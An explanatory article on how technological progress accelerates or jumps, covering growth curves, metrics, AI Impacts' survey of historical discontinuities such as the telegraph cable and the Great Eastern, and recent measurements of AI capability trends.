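# Acceleration and discontinuity in technological change

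## Growth curves and how progress is measured

Technological change is the improvement of tools, machines and methods over time. Some technologies improve by about the same percentage every year for decades, while others speed up or stall. A few leap far ahead of their past trend in a single advance, which forecasters call a discontinuity. Economists and historians study these patterns to explain long-run growth, and forecasters study them to judge how far to trust a trend line. Much of the recent work concerns artificial intelligence (AI), because AI systems now do some of the research used to improve AI.

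*Snowmass 2013 Computing Frontier Storage and Data Management* (2013), a planning document for particle physics, plotted how much computing a million dollars had bought for a few large experiments over three decades. The processing power it bought had doubled about every 1.3 years, although the data were also consistent with a marked slowdown from about 2010. Long-distance network capacity had jumped when deregulation ended the monopolies of Europe's post and telephone companies. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend in network capacity would have been badly wrong, and would have needed to know about telecoms policy to do better.

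Forecasts of AI cover a similar range. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sets out four OECD scenarios for AI progress to 2030 and pairs each with a precedent. Passenger aircraft gained speed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at 500 knots. The discovery of new antibiotics slowed after the 1960s, once researchers had found the easy ones. Computing power on chips doubled about every two years for five decades (Moore's law). DNA sequencing improved at an increasing percentage rate between 2000 and 2020. The report treats all four scenarios as plausible.

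### Metrics

A metric is a quantity used to measure progress, such as the cost per watt of a solar panel or the top speed of an aircraft. A technology has many metrics, and they may change at different rates. *Discovering a Regularity* (2019) tracked the energy of arrows, bolts, balls and bullets over ten centuries and found no exponential or faster trend. A combined measure, built from several attributes of each weapon, grew at an increasing percentage rate for about 800 years. The study derived the formula for this measure from historical data while also looking for a law of growth, so some of the regularity may come from the choice of metric.

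AI developers compare their models (trained programs) on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems. No score can pass 100 percent, so progress on a nearly solved benchmark looks slow however fast AI is improving. Scores also rank models without measuring how much they differ in ability. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* uses the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A model that solves half of them is probably better at mathematics than one that solves a third, but we can't tell from the scores how much better.

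### Five shapes of growth

Each table below starts from a value of 100. An ordinary scale gives every added unit the same height, while a logarithmic scale gives every doubling the same height. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 100 to 200 is therefore as tall as the step from 200 to 400. The bottom row of each table counts doublings since the start, which gives the height of each point on a logarithmic scale.

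Linear growth adds a fixed amount each year.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 |
| Growth over the year | | 100% | 50% | 33% | 25% | 20% |
| Doublings since the start | 0 | 1 | 1.58 | 2 | 2.32 | 2.58 |

A quantity that grows by the same amount each period makes a straight line on an ordinary scale, but its curve flattens on a logarithmic scale because each addition is a smaller share of the total.

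Exponential growth multiplies the value by a fixed factor each year.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Growth over the year | | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Doublings since the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

On an ordinary scale, this curve bends upward, and its early part always looks flat beside its latest part, wherever the chart ends. On a logarithmic scale, it is a straight line. Many technologies with long records roughly follow this curve. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites consistent evidence for constant yearly rates of improvement over the long term, with noisy short stretches that can be mistaken for S-curves.

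In super-exponential growth, the percentage growth rate keeps rising. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of a metric that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If that pattern continued for two more months, the metric would grow by 40 percent and then 50 percent.

| Month | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
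| Value | 100 | 110 | 132 | 172 | 240 | 360 |
| Growth over the month | | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Doublings since the start | 0 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 1.26 | 1.85 |

Super-exponential growth bends upward even on a logarithmic scale, so that is the natural scale for detecting it. Computing is a historical example. According to *What Next?*, a 1999 paper on research goals for information technology, computing performance per dollar doubled every seven years between 1890 and 1960, every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985, and every year from then on. That is annual growth of roughly 10, 35 and 100 percent. It is a judgement call whether to draw the record as one smooth curve or three straight lines, since the breaks roughly coincide with new kinds of electronics.

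Hyperbolic growth is super-exponential growth that follows a power law and reaches infinity at a finite date. In this table, the value is 600 divided by the number of years left until year 6.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 100 | 120 | 150 | 200 | 300 | 600 |
| Growth over the year | | 20% | 25% | 33% | 50% | 100% |
| Doublings since the start | 0 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1 | 1.58 | 2.58 |

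By year 5 this metric has only caught up with the linear one, but half a year later it has reached 1,200. The first doubling takes three years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into six years. On either scale the curve climbs towards a vertical line at year 6. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. It is a property of the formula, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Growth will hit some limit first, though a hyperbola may describe a long stretch of the climb before then.

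An S-curve grows nearly exponentially at first, then flattens as it approaches a ceiling. The standard version is the logistic curve, here with a ceiling of 1,700 and two-year steps.

| Year | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 100 | 340 | 850 | 1,360 | 1,600 | 1,674 |
| Growth over two years | | 240% | 150% | 60% | 18% | 5% |
| Doublings since the start | 0 | 1.77 | 3.09 | 3.77 | 4 | 4.07 |

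The value grows fastest at 850, half the ceiling, but its percentage growth rate falls from the start. On a logarithmic scale, the S-curve becomes a line that rises almost straight at first and then levels off. In its first year this metric grows by 89 percent, compared with 100 percent for the exponential above, and with noisy data a forecaster could easily mistake one for the other.

### How the metric changes the curve

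The same progress can follow different curves in different metrics. Chess players are rated on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly. But Elo is a logarithmic measure of playing strength, so, as Ord points out, the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

AI as a whole has this problem too. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks a "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human professional. Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores from many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index has risen roughly linearly, while time horizons have grown exponentially. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* calls the two charts "essentially the same picture with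 a transformed y-axis" and argues that neither measures capability itself. For example, the index has no natural units, and Epoch's score for OpenAI's GPT-5 went from 2.7 to 150 when Epoch changed the scale. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that developers share a different metric, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. That would make models easier to compare, but ability may not increase at a constant rate as prediction improves.

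*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to four AI metrics and checked how well each curve predicted later results left out of the fit. It used the logarithm of time horizons, so a straight line for that metric means exponential growth. Three metrics had accelerated, and two straight lines described them best, one for older models and one, two to three times as steep, for "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The fourth metric, a coding test that allows only five attempts, stayed on a single line. Several other upward-bending curves also fitted the three accelerating metrics well, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate.

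Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration in the index to April 2024 and finds a 40 percent acceleration in time horizons in October 2024. The agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence of faster progress than it seems, because people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. The *General capability* essay suggests that a shared quirk of measurement could have produced both accelerations.

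The choice of metric can even produce a singularity. Ord considers a machine's average time between failures, which goes to infinity when its reliability reaches 100 percent. At that point the machine is perfectly reliable at one kind of task, but nothing else about it has to be infinite.

### The growth equation and elasticity

Many models of accelerating progress start from one equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

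Progress per year, dA/dt, equals a constant k times A raised to the power p, where A is the present level of a technology in some metric. The growth exponent, p, sets how strongly the present level affects further progress.

When A doubles, yearly progress grows by a factor of 2^p. If p is 1, yearly progress also doubles, so the percentage growth rate stays the same and growth is exponential. If p is ½, yearly progress grows only by a factor of 1.41, so the technology gains more each year than it used to, but its percentage growth rate falls. If p is 2, yearly progress quadruples and the percentage growth rate doubles, as in the hyperbolic table above. If p is 0, growth is linear.

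Any p above 1 leads to a singularity in this equation after 1/(g(p − 1)) years, where g is the initial growth rate. For a technology that starts out growing at 10 percent a year, that means 10 years when p is 2, 100 years when p is 1.1 and 1,000 years when p is 1.01. In the last case, the growth rate would rise only from 10 to about 11 percent over the first century, and the curve would be hard to tell from an exponential.

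The equation also excludes super-exponential growth that is not hyperbolic. Ord shows that this limitation is peculiar to the power form. Growth under dA/dt = A log(A) eventually overtakes every exponential yet stays finite at every date, as does growth in the 10, 20, 30 percent pattern.

The exponent p is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent and the other inputs stay fixed. If a laboratory hires 1 percent more researchers and gets 0.5 percent more results, its elasticity of results with respect to researchers is 0.5. If that elasticity held at every size, doubling the staff would raise output by about 41 percent, since 2^0.5 is about 1.41. On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, an elasticity is the slope of the line. In the growth equation, p is the elasticity of yearly progress with respect to the level already reached. Cunningham,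 Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, stress that real elasticities can change as a technology advances, so a value above 1 today does not guarantee permanent acceleration.

### Feedback loops

A feedback loop exists when a system's output later becomes an input to the same system. In a reinforcing loop, a rise leads to a further rise. For example, a microphone near a loudspeaker picks up the speaker's sound and sends it back to be amplified repeatedly, producing a howl. In a damping loop, a rise triggers a response that counteracts it, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room.

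Ord writes the logistic curve as dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where K is the ceiling. The term kA alone would give exponential growth, and the subtracted term damps it. At the start of the S-curve table, where A is 100 and K is 1,700, the damping cancels only a seventeenth of the growth. It cancels half when A reaches 850 and all of it when A reaches the ceiling.

Many loops have several links, and the strength of such a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose a 1 percent better chip makes design software 2 percent more productive, and each 1 percent of extra productivity speeds up chip improvement by 0.4 percent. The elasticity around the loop is 2 × 0.4, or 0.8. If this is the only loop, 0.8 takes the place of p. The loop is reinforcing, but because 0.8 is below 1, the percentage growth rate still falls over time.

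### What goes into an AI model

Unlike ordinary software, which follows rules that programmers wrote by hand, an AI model gets its abilities from training. Developers first collect and clean data, mostly text and images. In pre-training, they feed the data through a neural network, a web of simple calculating units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the network makes an error. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the model, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Running the finished model is called inference.

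The *International AI Safety Report 2026* traces AI progress to three inputs. Computing power, or compute, has grown about fivefold a year for the largest training runs, which would multiply it about 3,000 times in five years. Training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year. Better algorithms, the methods by which a model learns and runs, have cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year, a gain researchers call algorithmic efficiency. For example, Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, at predicting text fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

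People supply the remaining input. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides their work into engineering and research. Engineers write code, set up infrastructure and oversee training. Researchers test ideas in experiments, many of which are trial training runs that never become products. These experiments use far more compute than training the final model. Cunningham and colleagues cite Josh You's 2025 estimate that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10 percent.

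## What counts as a discontinuity

People call progress sudden when a new record is far above the old trend, when the rate of progress rises permanently, when growth keeps speeding up, or when a formula fitted to the data goes to infinity. Several of these can be true of a technology at once, but each implies a different forecast.

The first transatlantic telegraph cable was a discontinuity, a single advance far ahead of the past trend. Ships took over a week to carry a message from New York to London. In 1858, the cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*).

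A change of slope is a lasting rise in the rate of progress. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of case studies by the research group AI Impacts, gives the land speed record as an example. The record had been rising by 1.8 miles per hour each year, but soon after the first jet-powered car it was rising by 164. A forecaster should expect the old rate to resume from a higher level after a pure jump, but the new rate to continue after a change of slope. Jumps and changes of slope often occur together. In 1956, the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft put the airspeed record 19 years ahead of its trend, and yearly gains went from 16 to 129 miles per hour.

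Super-exponential growth can occur without a jump or a break, but an exponential extrapolated from it falls further and further below the actual values. A fitted formula can also reach a singularity even if no single advance stands out from the curve.

The everyday words don't make these differences clear. In debates about AI, "continuous" progress can be extremely fast if it follows slightly slower progress. *Continuous takeoff is a bad name* argues that the label obscures what the two sides believe.

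### Counting years of progress

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years early it arrived. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the procedure:

1. Choose a metric and collect the best known value at each date.
2. Draw a trend through the earlier points only, usually a straight line or an exponential, and take its average yearly rate.
3. Divide the new gain by that rate. The result is the number of years of progress the advance contains.
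4. Subtract the years that passed since the last record.

Suppose a metric had been rising by 2 units a year, and the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units. A new machine reaches 800. The gain of 200 units is 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and it took 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the calculation uses doublings. If a metric normally doubles every ten years and then doubles three times in five years, it has made 30 years of progress in 5, so the discontinuity is 25 years.

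AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is between 10 and 100 years and large if it is at least 100, so the jump to 800 units is moderate. Either kind is also called robust if a researcher judged it a clear departure from a well-established trend. In the survey of 38 trends, only 20 of the 88 measured jumps were judged robust.

The subtraction in the last step usefully gives a discontinuity of zero when a metric stands still for a century and then makes up all the expected progress at once. Steady super-exponential growth doesn't produce a large discontinuity either. If a metric grows by 10 percent in one month, then by 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent in the months that follow, it is just under a month ahead of its average past growth each time, although after five months it stands at more than twice the level that 10 percent growth would have given.

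The size of a jump also depends on how fast the old trend was rising. If the metric above had been rising by 20 units a year instead of 2, the same leap to 800 would be a jump of only 5 years. A ten-year threshold is therefore hard to reach for a fast-moving technology. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its capabilities index rose by 6 points a year for ordinary language models and has risen by 14 a year for reasoning models since September 2024. The first model on the steeper trend, OpenAI's o1-mini, scored 6.6 points above the best model of three months earlier, which put it about ten months ahead of the old trend. That is not a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard, even though the rate of progress more than doubled.

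### The *Great Eastern*

The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, had about six times the volume of any other ship at the time. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed it to carry 4,000 passengers from England to Australia without refuelling. That route never had enough traffic, and the ship lost money for years before its owners sold it for laying telegraph cable.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* compares the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's largest warships because it lacked a long record for ships in general. The substitution is reasonable, since the world's largest ship three years earlier was only about 4 percent bigger than the largest warship. The Navy's largest ship to that point measured 3,759 tons and the *Great Eastern* 22,990, by an old measure of cargo capacity calculated from a ship's length and width. The jump equals 416 years of progress on an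 exponential trend, or 407 years if size is measured by displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside.

But the Navy's ships had been growing faster than exponentially, and AI Impacts found that a hyperbola fitted them well:

tonnage = (1 / (c × year + d))^(1/3)

Here c and d are constants chosen to fit the record. The denominator shrinks over time and reaches zero in about 1869, when the formula gives ships of infinite size. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 years ahead of this curve for tonnage and 13 years ahead of the matching curve for displacement.

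The hyperbola doesn't explain the size of the *Great Eastern*. Because the curve goes to infinity in 1869, any ship launched in 1858 is at most 11 years early, however large it is. Drawn from the Navy's 1852 record to the singularity, the curve passes through about 4,300 tons in 1858 and doesn't reach the ship's 22,990 tons until roughly a month before the singularity. The ship was more than five times the size that either curve predicts for 1858. Near a singularity, it is better to compare sizes directly than to measure a discontinuity in years of progress.

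The size of a discontinuity also depends on where the trend starts. The 416-year figure implies that record tonnage had been growing by about 0.4 percent a year. It grew by 0.8 percent a year from 1804 to 1852, and by 1.5 percent a year from 1839 to 1852. Using those rates instead cuts the jump to about 210 and 120 years, respectively.

Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* uses the ship's length and gets a jump of 41 years, the time until a longer ship appeared in 1899. This is a different kind of measure because it counts how long the world actually took to catch up, which nobody could have known in 1858. The result is far shorter because shipbuilders sped up.

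| Way of measuring the *Great Eastern* | Years early |
|---|---|
| Tonnage, AI Impacts' exponential trend | 416 |
| Displacement, AI Impacts' exponential trend | 407 |
| Tonnage, exponential trend from 1804 | about 210 |
| Tonnage, exponential trend from 1839 | about 120 |
| Length, wait until a longer ship | 41 |
| Displacement, hyperbolic trend | 13 |
| Tonnage, hyperbolic trend | 11 |

Every exponential version makes the jump large, so that verdict is fairly safe. The exact number of years is not.

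### Scales and metrics

Chess ratings show how the choice of scale can create or avoid a jump. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) put the historical gain of the best chess programs at about 50 Elo points a year. Every 50 points multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.33, so a linear rise in Elo means the odds grow by about 33 percent a year. The predicted results are the same on either scale. Any linear trend can be converted into an exponential one in this way, and vice versa.

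People disagree about which scale is natural. Princeton CITP favors Elo because chess officials adopted it long before anyone argued about AI, and because the US Chess Federation's skill classes are evenly spaced on it. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* favors the odds. It describes a game in which each player puts tickets into a hat and one ticket is drawn to decide the winner. A player's strength is the number of tickets they put in.

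The choice of scale doesn't affect how jumps are measured, as long as the trend has the right shape for its scale. Suppose a program gains 50 points a year for ten years and then 250 points in the eleventh.

| Scale | Trend | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | Straight line | 4 years |
| Odds of winning | Exponential | 4 years |
| Odds of winning | Straight line | 33 years |

The last row reflects a fitting error, because a straight line through the odds would make even an ordinary gain of 50 points in a year look two and a half years early.

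Progress in computer chess has been very smooth. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump worth ten years of progress on a Swedish rating list between 1984 and 2018, and only one worth four years, in 2008. A much stronger program arrived that year, but part of the jump came from the testers moving some programs to a faster computer.

For other metrics, the right shape is less obvious. Sempere looked at the record time for travelling around the world and measured progress both in time saved and in halvings of the time. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 took 108 minutes and cut the record by 31 hours. Records had been falling by about 6 hours a year, so Gagarin was 1 year ahead of a straight-line trend, but 27.5 years ahead when progress is measured in halvings. The straight line is the worse choice here, since extending it would give negative travel times within four months of his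 flight.

An event can also be a jump in one metric and not in another. The telegraph cable was faster than a ship for short messages, but slower for messages of more than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in energy per kilogram but not clearly ahead in cost. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, which had barely moved since the pyramids. Among structures still standing in 1889, it was only 54 years ahead, because older towers had come down and the record had been climbing again from a lower level.

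AI forecasters face the same choice when a new model appears. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, compared two versions of the capabilities index for Anthropic's model Mythos. Anthropic's version showed about six months of progress in two, which put Mythos four months ahead of trend. On outside estimates of its score on Epoch's version, Mythos was on trend. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and more autonomous tasks. If so, Mythos may have jumped in those skills but not in others. The jump could also be a fluke, or the result of an unusually large training run.

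### Sparse records and starting dates

When records are far apart, progress on a metric can speed up between them, and the whole gain then shows up in one data point. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 scores 10 to 25 years on cotton cleaned per worker per day. Two obscure gins from 1747 and 1788 score over a thousand years each, most likely because historians know so little about earlier machines. For book production, AI Impacts had only one count every 50 or 100 years, and the data were noisy, so a count could easily be a century ahead of the best-guess curve without anything remarkable having happened.

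AI Impacts does not measure a point if there are fewer than two earlier points or if it suspects that earlier records are missing. The "robust" label is meant to exclude the remaining doubtful cases, but one researcher decides by eye which cases get it.

Analysts must also decide when an old trend has ended. AI Impacts usually waits for two fast points in a row and starts a new trend at the third. This is sensible, since one fast point could be noise, but a different rule gives different jumps. The land speed records contain no jump of ten years or more if a single straight line is fitted to them all, but four, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years, if they are split into several shorter lines. In 1987, the material YBCO raised the highest known temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance. That rise was 140 years early at the old rate of 0.41 degrees a year, but would have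 been about nine years early at the 5.7 degrees a year that followed.

The size of a change in slope is just as sensitive to where the analyst puts the break. Epoch AI found a 90 percent acceleration in its index when it split the record at April 2024. Splitting the record between ordinary and reasoning models gives slopes of 6 and 14 points a year respectively, an acceleration of more than 130 percent.

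### The hindsight objection

Some critics think classifying changes as continuous or discontinuous is close to useless. With enough archives and enough variables to choose from, they argue, a historian can make any event look continuous. Case counts in a pandemic follow a smooth curve, but a government may still have only two weeks to respond. These critics would rather ask whether a change happened too fast for the people who had to deal with it. European ships may have improved gradually, but their arrival was sudden for the Aztecs.

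AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity by comparing each advance with what a forecaster could have extrapolated beforehand. The method redraws the trend at every data point from the data up to then, so a smooth curve that someone discovers a century later doesn't cancel a jump that contemporaries had no way to predict. This is a good answer about prediction, but the critics' point about impact still stands, because perfectly predictable exponential growth can still overwhelm people who weren't watching it or couldn't act in time.

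Hindsight also affects the choice of metric and curve. AI Impacts chose its hyperbola for ship size from a record that runs to 1876, well after the *Great Eastern*. The speed at which a weapon could cross the Atlantic jumped by about 500 years' worth of progress in 1957, when the first intercontinental missile flew. Grace points out that someone who followed rocket speeds, which were rising faster than aircraft speeds, could have predicted the jump. But that person would have had to know in advance to follow rockets.

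The objection also works in reverse, since with enough metrics anything can look discontinuous. AI Impacts gives the example of weekly seltzer deliveries to one researcher's street, which rose sharply when the household found a cheap shop. It excluded such contrived metrics, but it did look for jumps. Sempere likewise cautions that the *Great Eastern* came up because it was surprising, so it isn't evidence of how common such jumps are.

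A stricter test is to score each curve only on data left out of the fit, as Epoch AI did for its AI metrics. Epoch started with as few as four or five data points, refitted the curves as it added each new point, and judged them mainly on their predictions for the next six months. Six months is a short time, though, to distinguish a straight line from a curve that diverges from it over several years.

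## How often technologies have jumped in the past

AI Impacts began its survey of historical jumps in 2015 to get a baseline for AI. If most technologies jump at some point, a jump in AI would need no special explanation. AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty on its website and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. The researchers then looked for a metric with a usable record near each suggestion. For example, if someone had told them that fishing hooks became much stronger in 1997, they might have looked up the strength of hooks, their cost and how many fish one hook could catch. They favoured cases that seemed likely to contain a jump and had easily available data. They have not yet investigated about fifty of the suggestions.

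The finished cases cover 38 trends in 21 areas. AI Impacts found at least one jump of more than ten years in 20 of those trends, and 88 such jumps in all. Because one event can cause jumps in several trends, the 88 jumps came from 63 events. Grace judged that only 15 of those events caused robust jumps, which clearly break with an established trend. Ten of the 15 caused jumps of more than a century.

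| Event | Year | Metric | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, Egypt | about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | about 8,500 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
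| Paris Gun, a German artillery piece | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers and of weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, New York | 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | about 500 |
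| The superconductor YBCO | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Grace expects mistakes in the details but would be surprised if the list gained or lost more than three events. The pyramid is the least well documented. AI Impacts put the previous tallest structure, a ziggurat, at 13 metres, but Grace later noticed that a temple of about the same height had stood on top of it. Djoser's pyramid was 62.5 metres high, so it would still have been more than twice as tall as anything before it.

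### The transatlantic telegraph

The 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable barely worked. Its signals were so weak that operators had to confirm and repeat them, which is why Queen Victoria's 98-word message to President Buchanan took 16 hours. One engineer tried to fix this by raising the voltage, but that blew out the insulation after only 400 messages, according to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018), and the cable stopped working within about six weeks.

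Cyrus West Field, who seems to have led all five attempts to lay a cable, couldn't raise the money for another try until 1864. The next cable snapped in 1865 with more than a thousand miles already on the seabed. Field started a new company, and in July 1866 the *Great Eastern* laid a cable that lasted. Grace thinks Field's persistence may have brought the telegraph forward by years. His persistence would have had little effect on the size of the jump, since any working cable was far faster than a ship.

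AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* compares ships and cables by the average speed, in knots, at which they carried a 140-character message. The fastest ships averaged about 11 knots in 1841 and 14 knots in 1856, a gain of 0.21 knots a year. The first cable reached the equivalent of 455 knots, a gain that would have taken more than two thousand years at the ships' rate of progress. The second cable reached about 35,400 knots, which was a larger improvement by ratio but a smaller jump when measured in years of progress at the previous rate. This is because the trend then included the first cable, which raised the average gain since 1841 to about 26 knots a year.

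| Cable | Previous record | New record | Jump on a straight-line trend | Jump on an exponential trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1858 | 14 knots | 455 knots | 2,085 years | about 200 years |
| 1866 | 455 knots | 35,400 knots | 1,335 years | about 12 years |

AI Impacts used a linear trend. The last column applies its method to an exponential trend through the same points, since fifteen years of steamship records are not enough to tell which trend is right. The 1858 cable is a large jump on both. The 1866 cable is a large jump on the exponential trend only if the 1858 cable, which had failed, is left out. Leaving it out seems fair, because people had gone back to sending messages by ship for eight years. Measured against the trend for ships, the 1866 cable was roughly 450 years early.

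Transatlantic message speed is also a narrow metric. Telegraphs already worked on land, and some countries had earlier used chains of signalling towers, but neither could cross an ocean. AI Impacts therefore expected a jump to be more likely in transatlantic message speed than in message speed generally.

Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, measured how the second cable affected trade in cotton, which made up more than half of US exports. Merchants bought cotton in New York and sold it in Liverpool. Their news of Liverpool prices was 7 to 15 days old until July 1866, when the cable cut the delay to one day. Using daily newspaper reports from the year before and the year after, Steinwender found that the price gap between the two ports became smaller and steadier, while exports rose on average and varied more from day to day as merchants responded to news.

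The American Civil War had only just ended, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the cable was responsible. But Steinwender found the same pattern on a smaller scale when the weather gave steamships a fast crossing, and prices in the markets diverged again whenever the new cable broke down. The gain was worth about 8 percent of the annual value of American cotton exports, which is a lot for one cable but far less than a jump of 1,335 years suggests.

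### Base rates

AI Impacts found a large robust jump in 12 of its 38 trends, or 32 percent. But some of the trends overlap. Three of the 12 are measures of structure height, for which the Pyramid of Djoser broke all the records at once, and two are measures of the *Great Eastern*. Counted by area, 9 of 21 areas had a large robust jump, or 43 percent.

These figures cover long stretches of history, so the chance in any one year is much lower. The average trend had 0.001 large robust jumps a year, or about a 1 percent chance per decade. Trends that had at least one averaged 0.002 a year. Large robust jumps made up 1.4 percent of new records, but they accounted for 14 percent of all the progress in the average trend.

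The yearly rate of jumps depends heavily on how the years are averaged. If every year of every trend counts equally, the rate for jumps of any size is only about 0.02 percent a year, because a few records begin with thousands of years of poor data. Most of the jumps happened after 1800, perhaps because progress sped up or because better records survive.

AI Impacts treats its rates as a loose upper bound on how often technologies jump, because it searched for jumps, asked other people to suggest them, and dropped many cases for lack of data. A random sample of trends would probably contain fewer jumps. AI Impacts also studied some trends for only part of their history, so it could have missed jumps outside that period, but this seems unlikely to outweigh the effect of deliberately searching for jumps.

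Another AI Impacts page describes jumps of more than about ten years as rare. By the end of the survey, Grace thought jumps were more common than they had first seemed, though "still not that common". Early on, many promising suggestions had turned out to be cases of smooth progress, which Grace took as a sign that jumps hardly ever happen. Better suggestions came in later, and the team also found jumps where it wasn't looking for them.

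### Changes of slope

In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those, a change coincided with a jump. Grace made this count quickly and wants someone to check it. If it holds up, a forecaster who sees a jump should also expect faster progress afterwards. Part of the link may come from sparse records, which can make the start of a steeper trend look like a jump. The Pyramid of Djoser, for example, was the first of five pyramids that in turn raised the height record, taking it to 146.5 metres in about a century.

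| Metric | When the slope changed | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest superconducting temperature | 1987 | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year |
| Books produced in Western Europe | After the printing press | Doubling every 104 years | Doubling every 43 years |
| Airspeed record | 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year |
| Land speed record | Soon after the first jet-powered car | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year |
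| Brightest artificial light | Around 1943 | About 0.5 percent a year | About 90 percent a year |

The first superconductor, discovered in 1911, was mercury, which loses its electrical resistance only below about 4 kelvin (4 degrees Celsius above absolute zero). By the 1970s the record had risen only to 23 kelvin, and the leading theory seemed to rule out anything above about 30. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at 35 kelvin. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* scores that discovery as a jump of 26 years, which Grace didn't consider robust because the earlier trend was uneven. The discovery mattered mainly because it pointed researchers to a new family of materials. A year later they found YBCO, a related ceramic that worked at 93 kelvin, and by 1993 the record was above 130.

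The fast progress then stopped, at least for materials at ordinary pressure. Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures* reports that the record stood at about 133 kelvin for more than 30 years before researchers raised it to about 150. Had it risen by 5.7 kelvin a year, it would have passed room temperature in that time. Other materials superconduct close to room temperature, but only under very high pressure.

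New rates of progress vary widely in how long they last. The figure of 129 mph a year for aircraft covers only the nine years to 1965, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*. Light intensity kept up its new rate for 65 years, mostly because of lasers. The rate may also change before any jump. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* found no jump at the first jet-powered car. The first two jumps came with later jet cars, when the record was already rising quickly.

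### Trends without jumps

Eighteen of the trends, including some that involve famous inventions such as penicillin, had no jump of more than ten years. Doctors first treated a patient with penicillin in 1941, and US factories were mass-producing it by 1944. Yet AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* found no jump in US deaths from syphilis between 1916 and 2015, or in the number of cases. Deaths fell fastest just before penicillin could have been in wide use.

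Penicillin replaced a syphilis drug that already worked, and it doesn't seem to have been much more effective in patients who completed treatment. It was far less unpleasant, so more people were likely to take it. A measure of the total burden of treatment might show a bigger improvement, but no good data exist, and that burden was already falling quickly. Not long before penicillin, doctors had been treating syphilis with mercury or by deliberately giving patients malaria.

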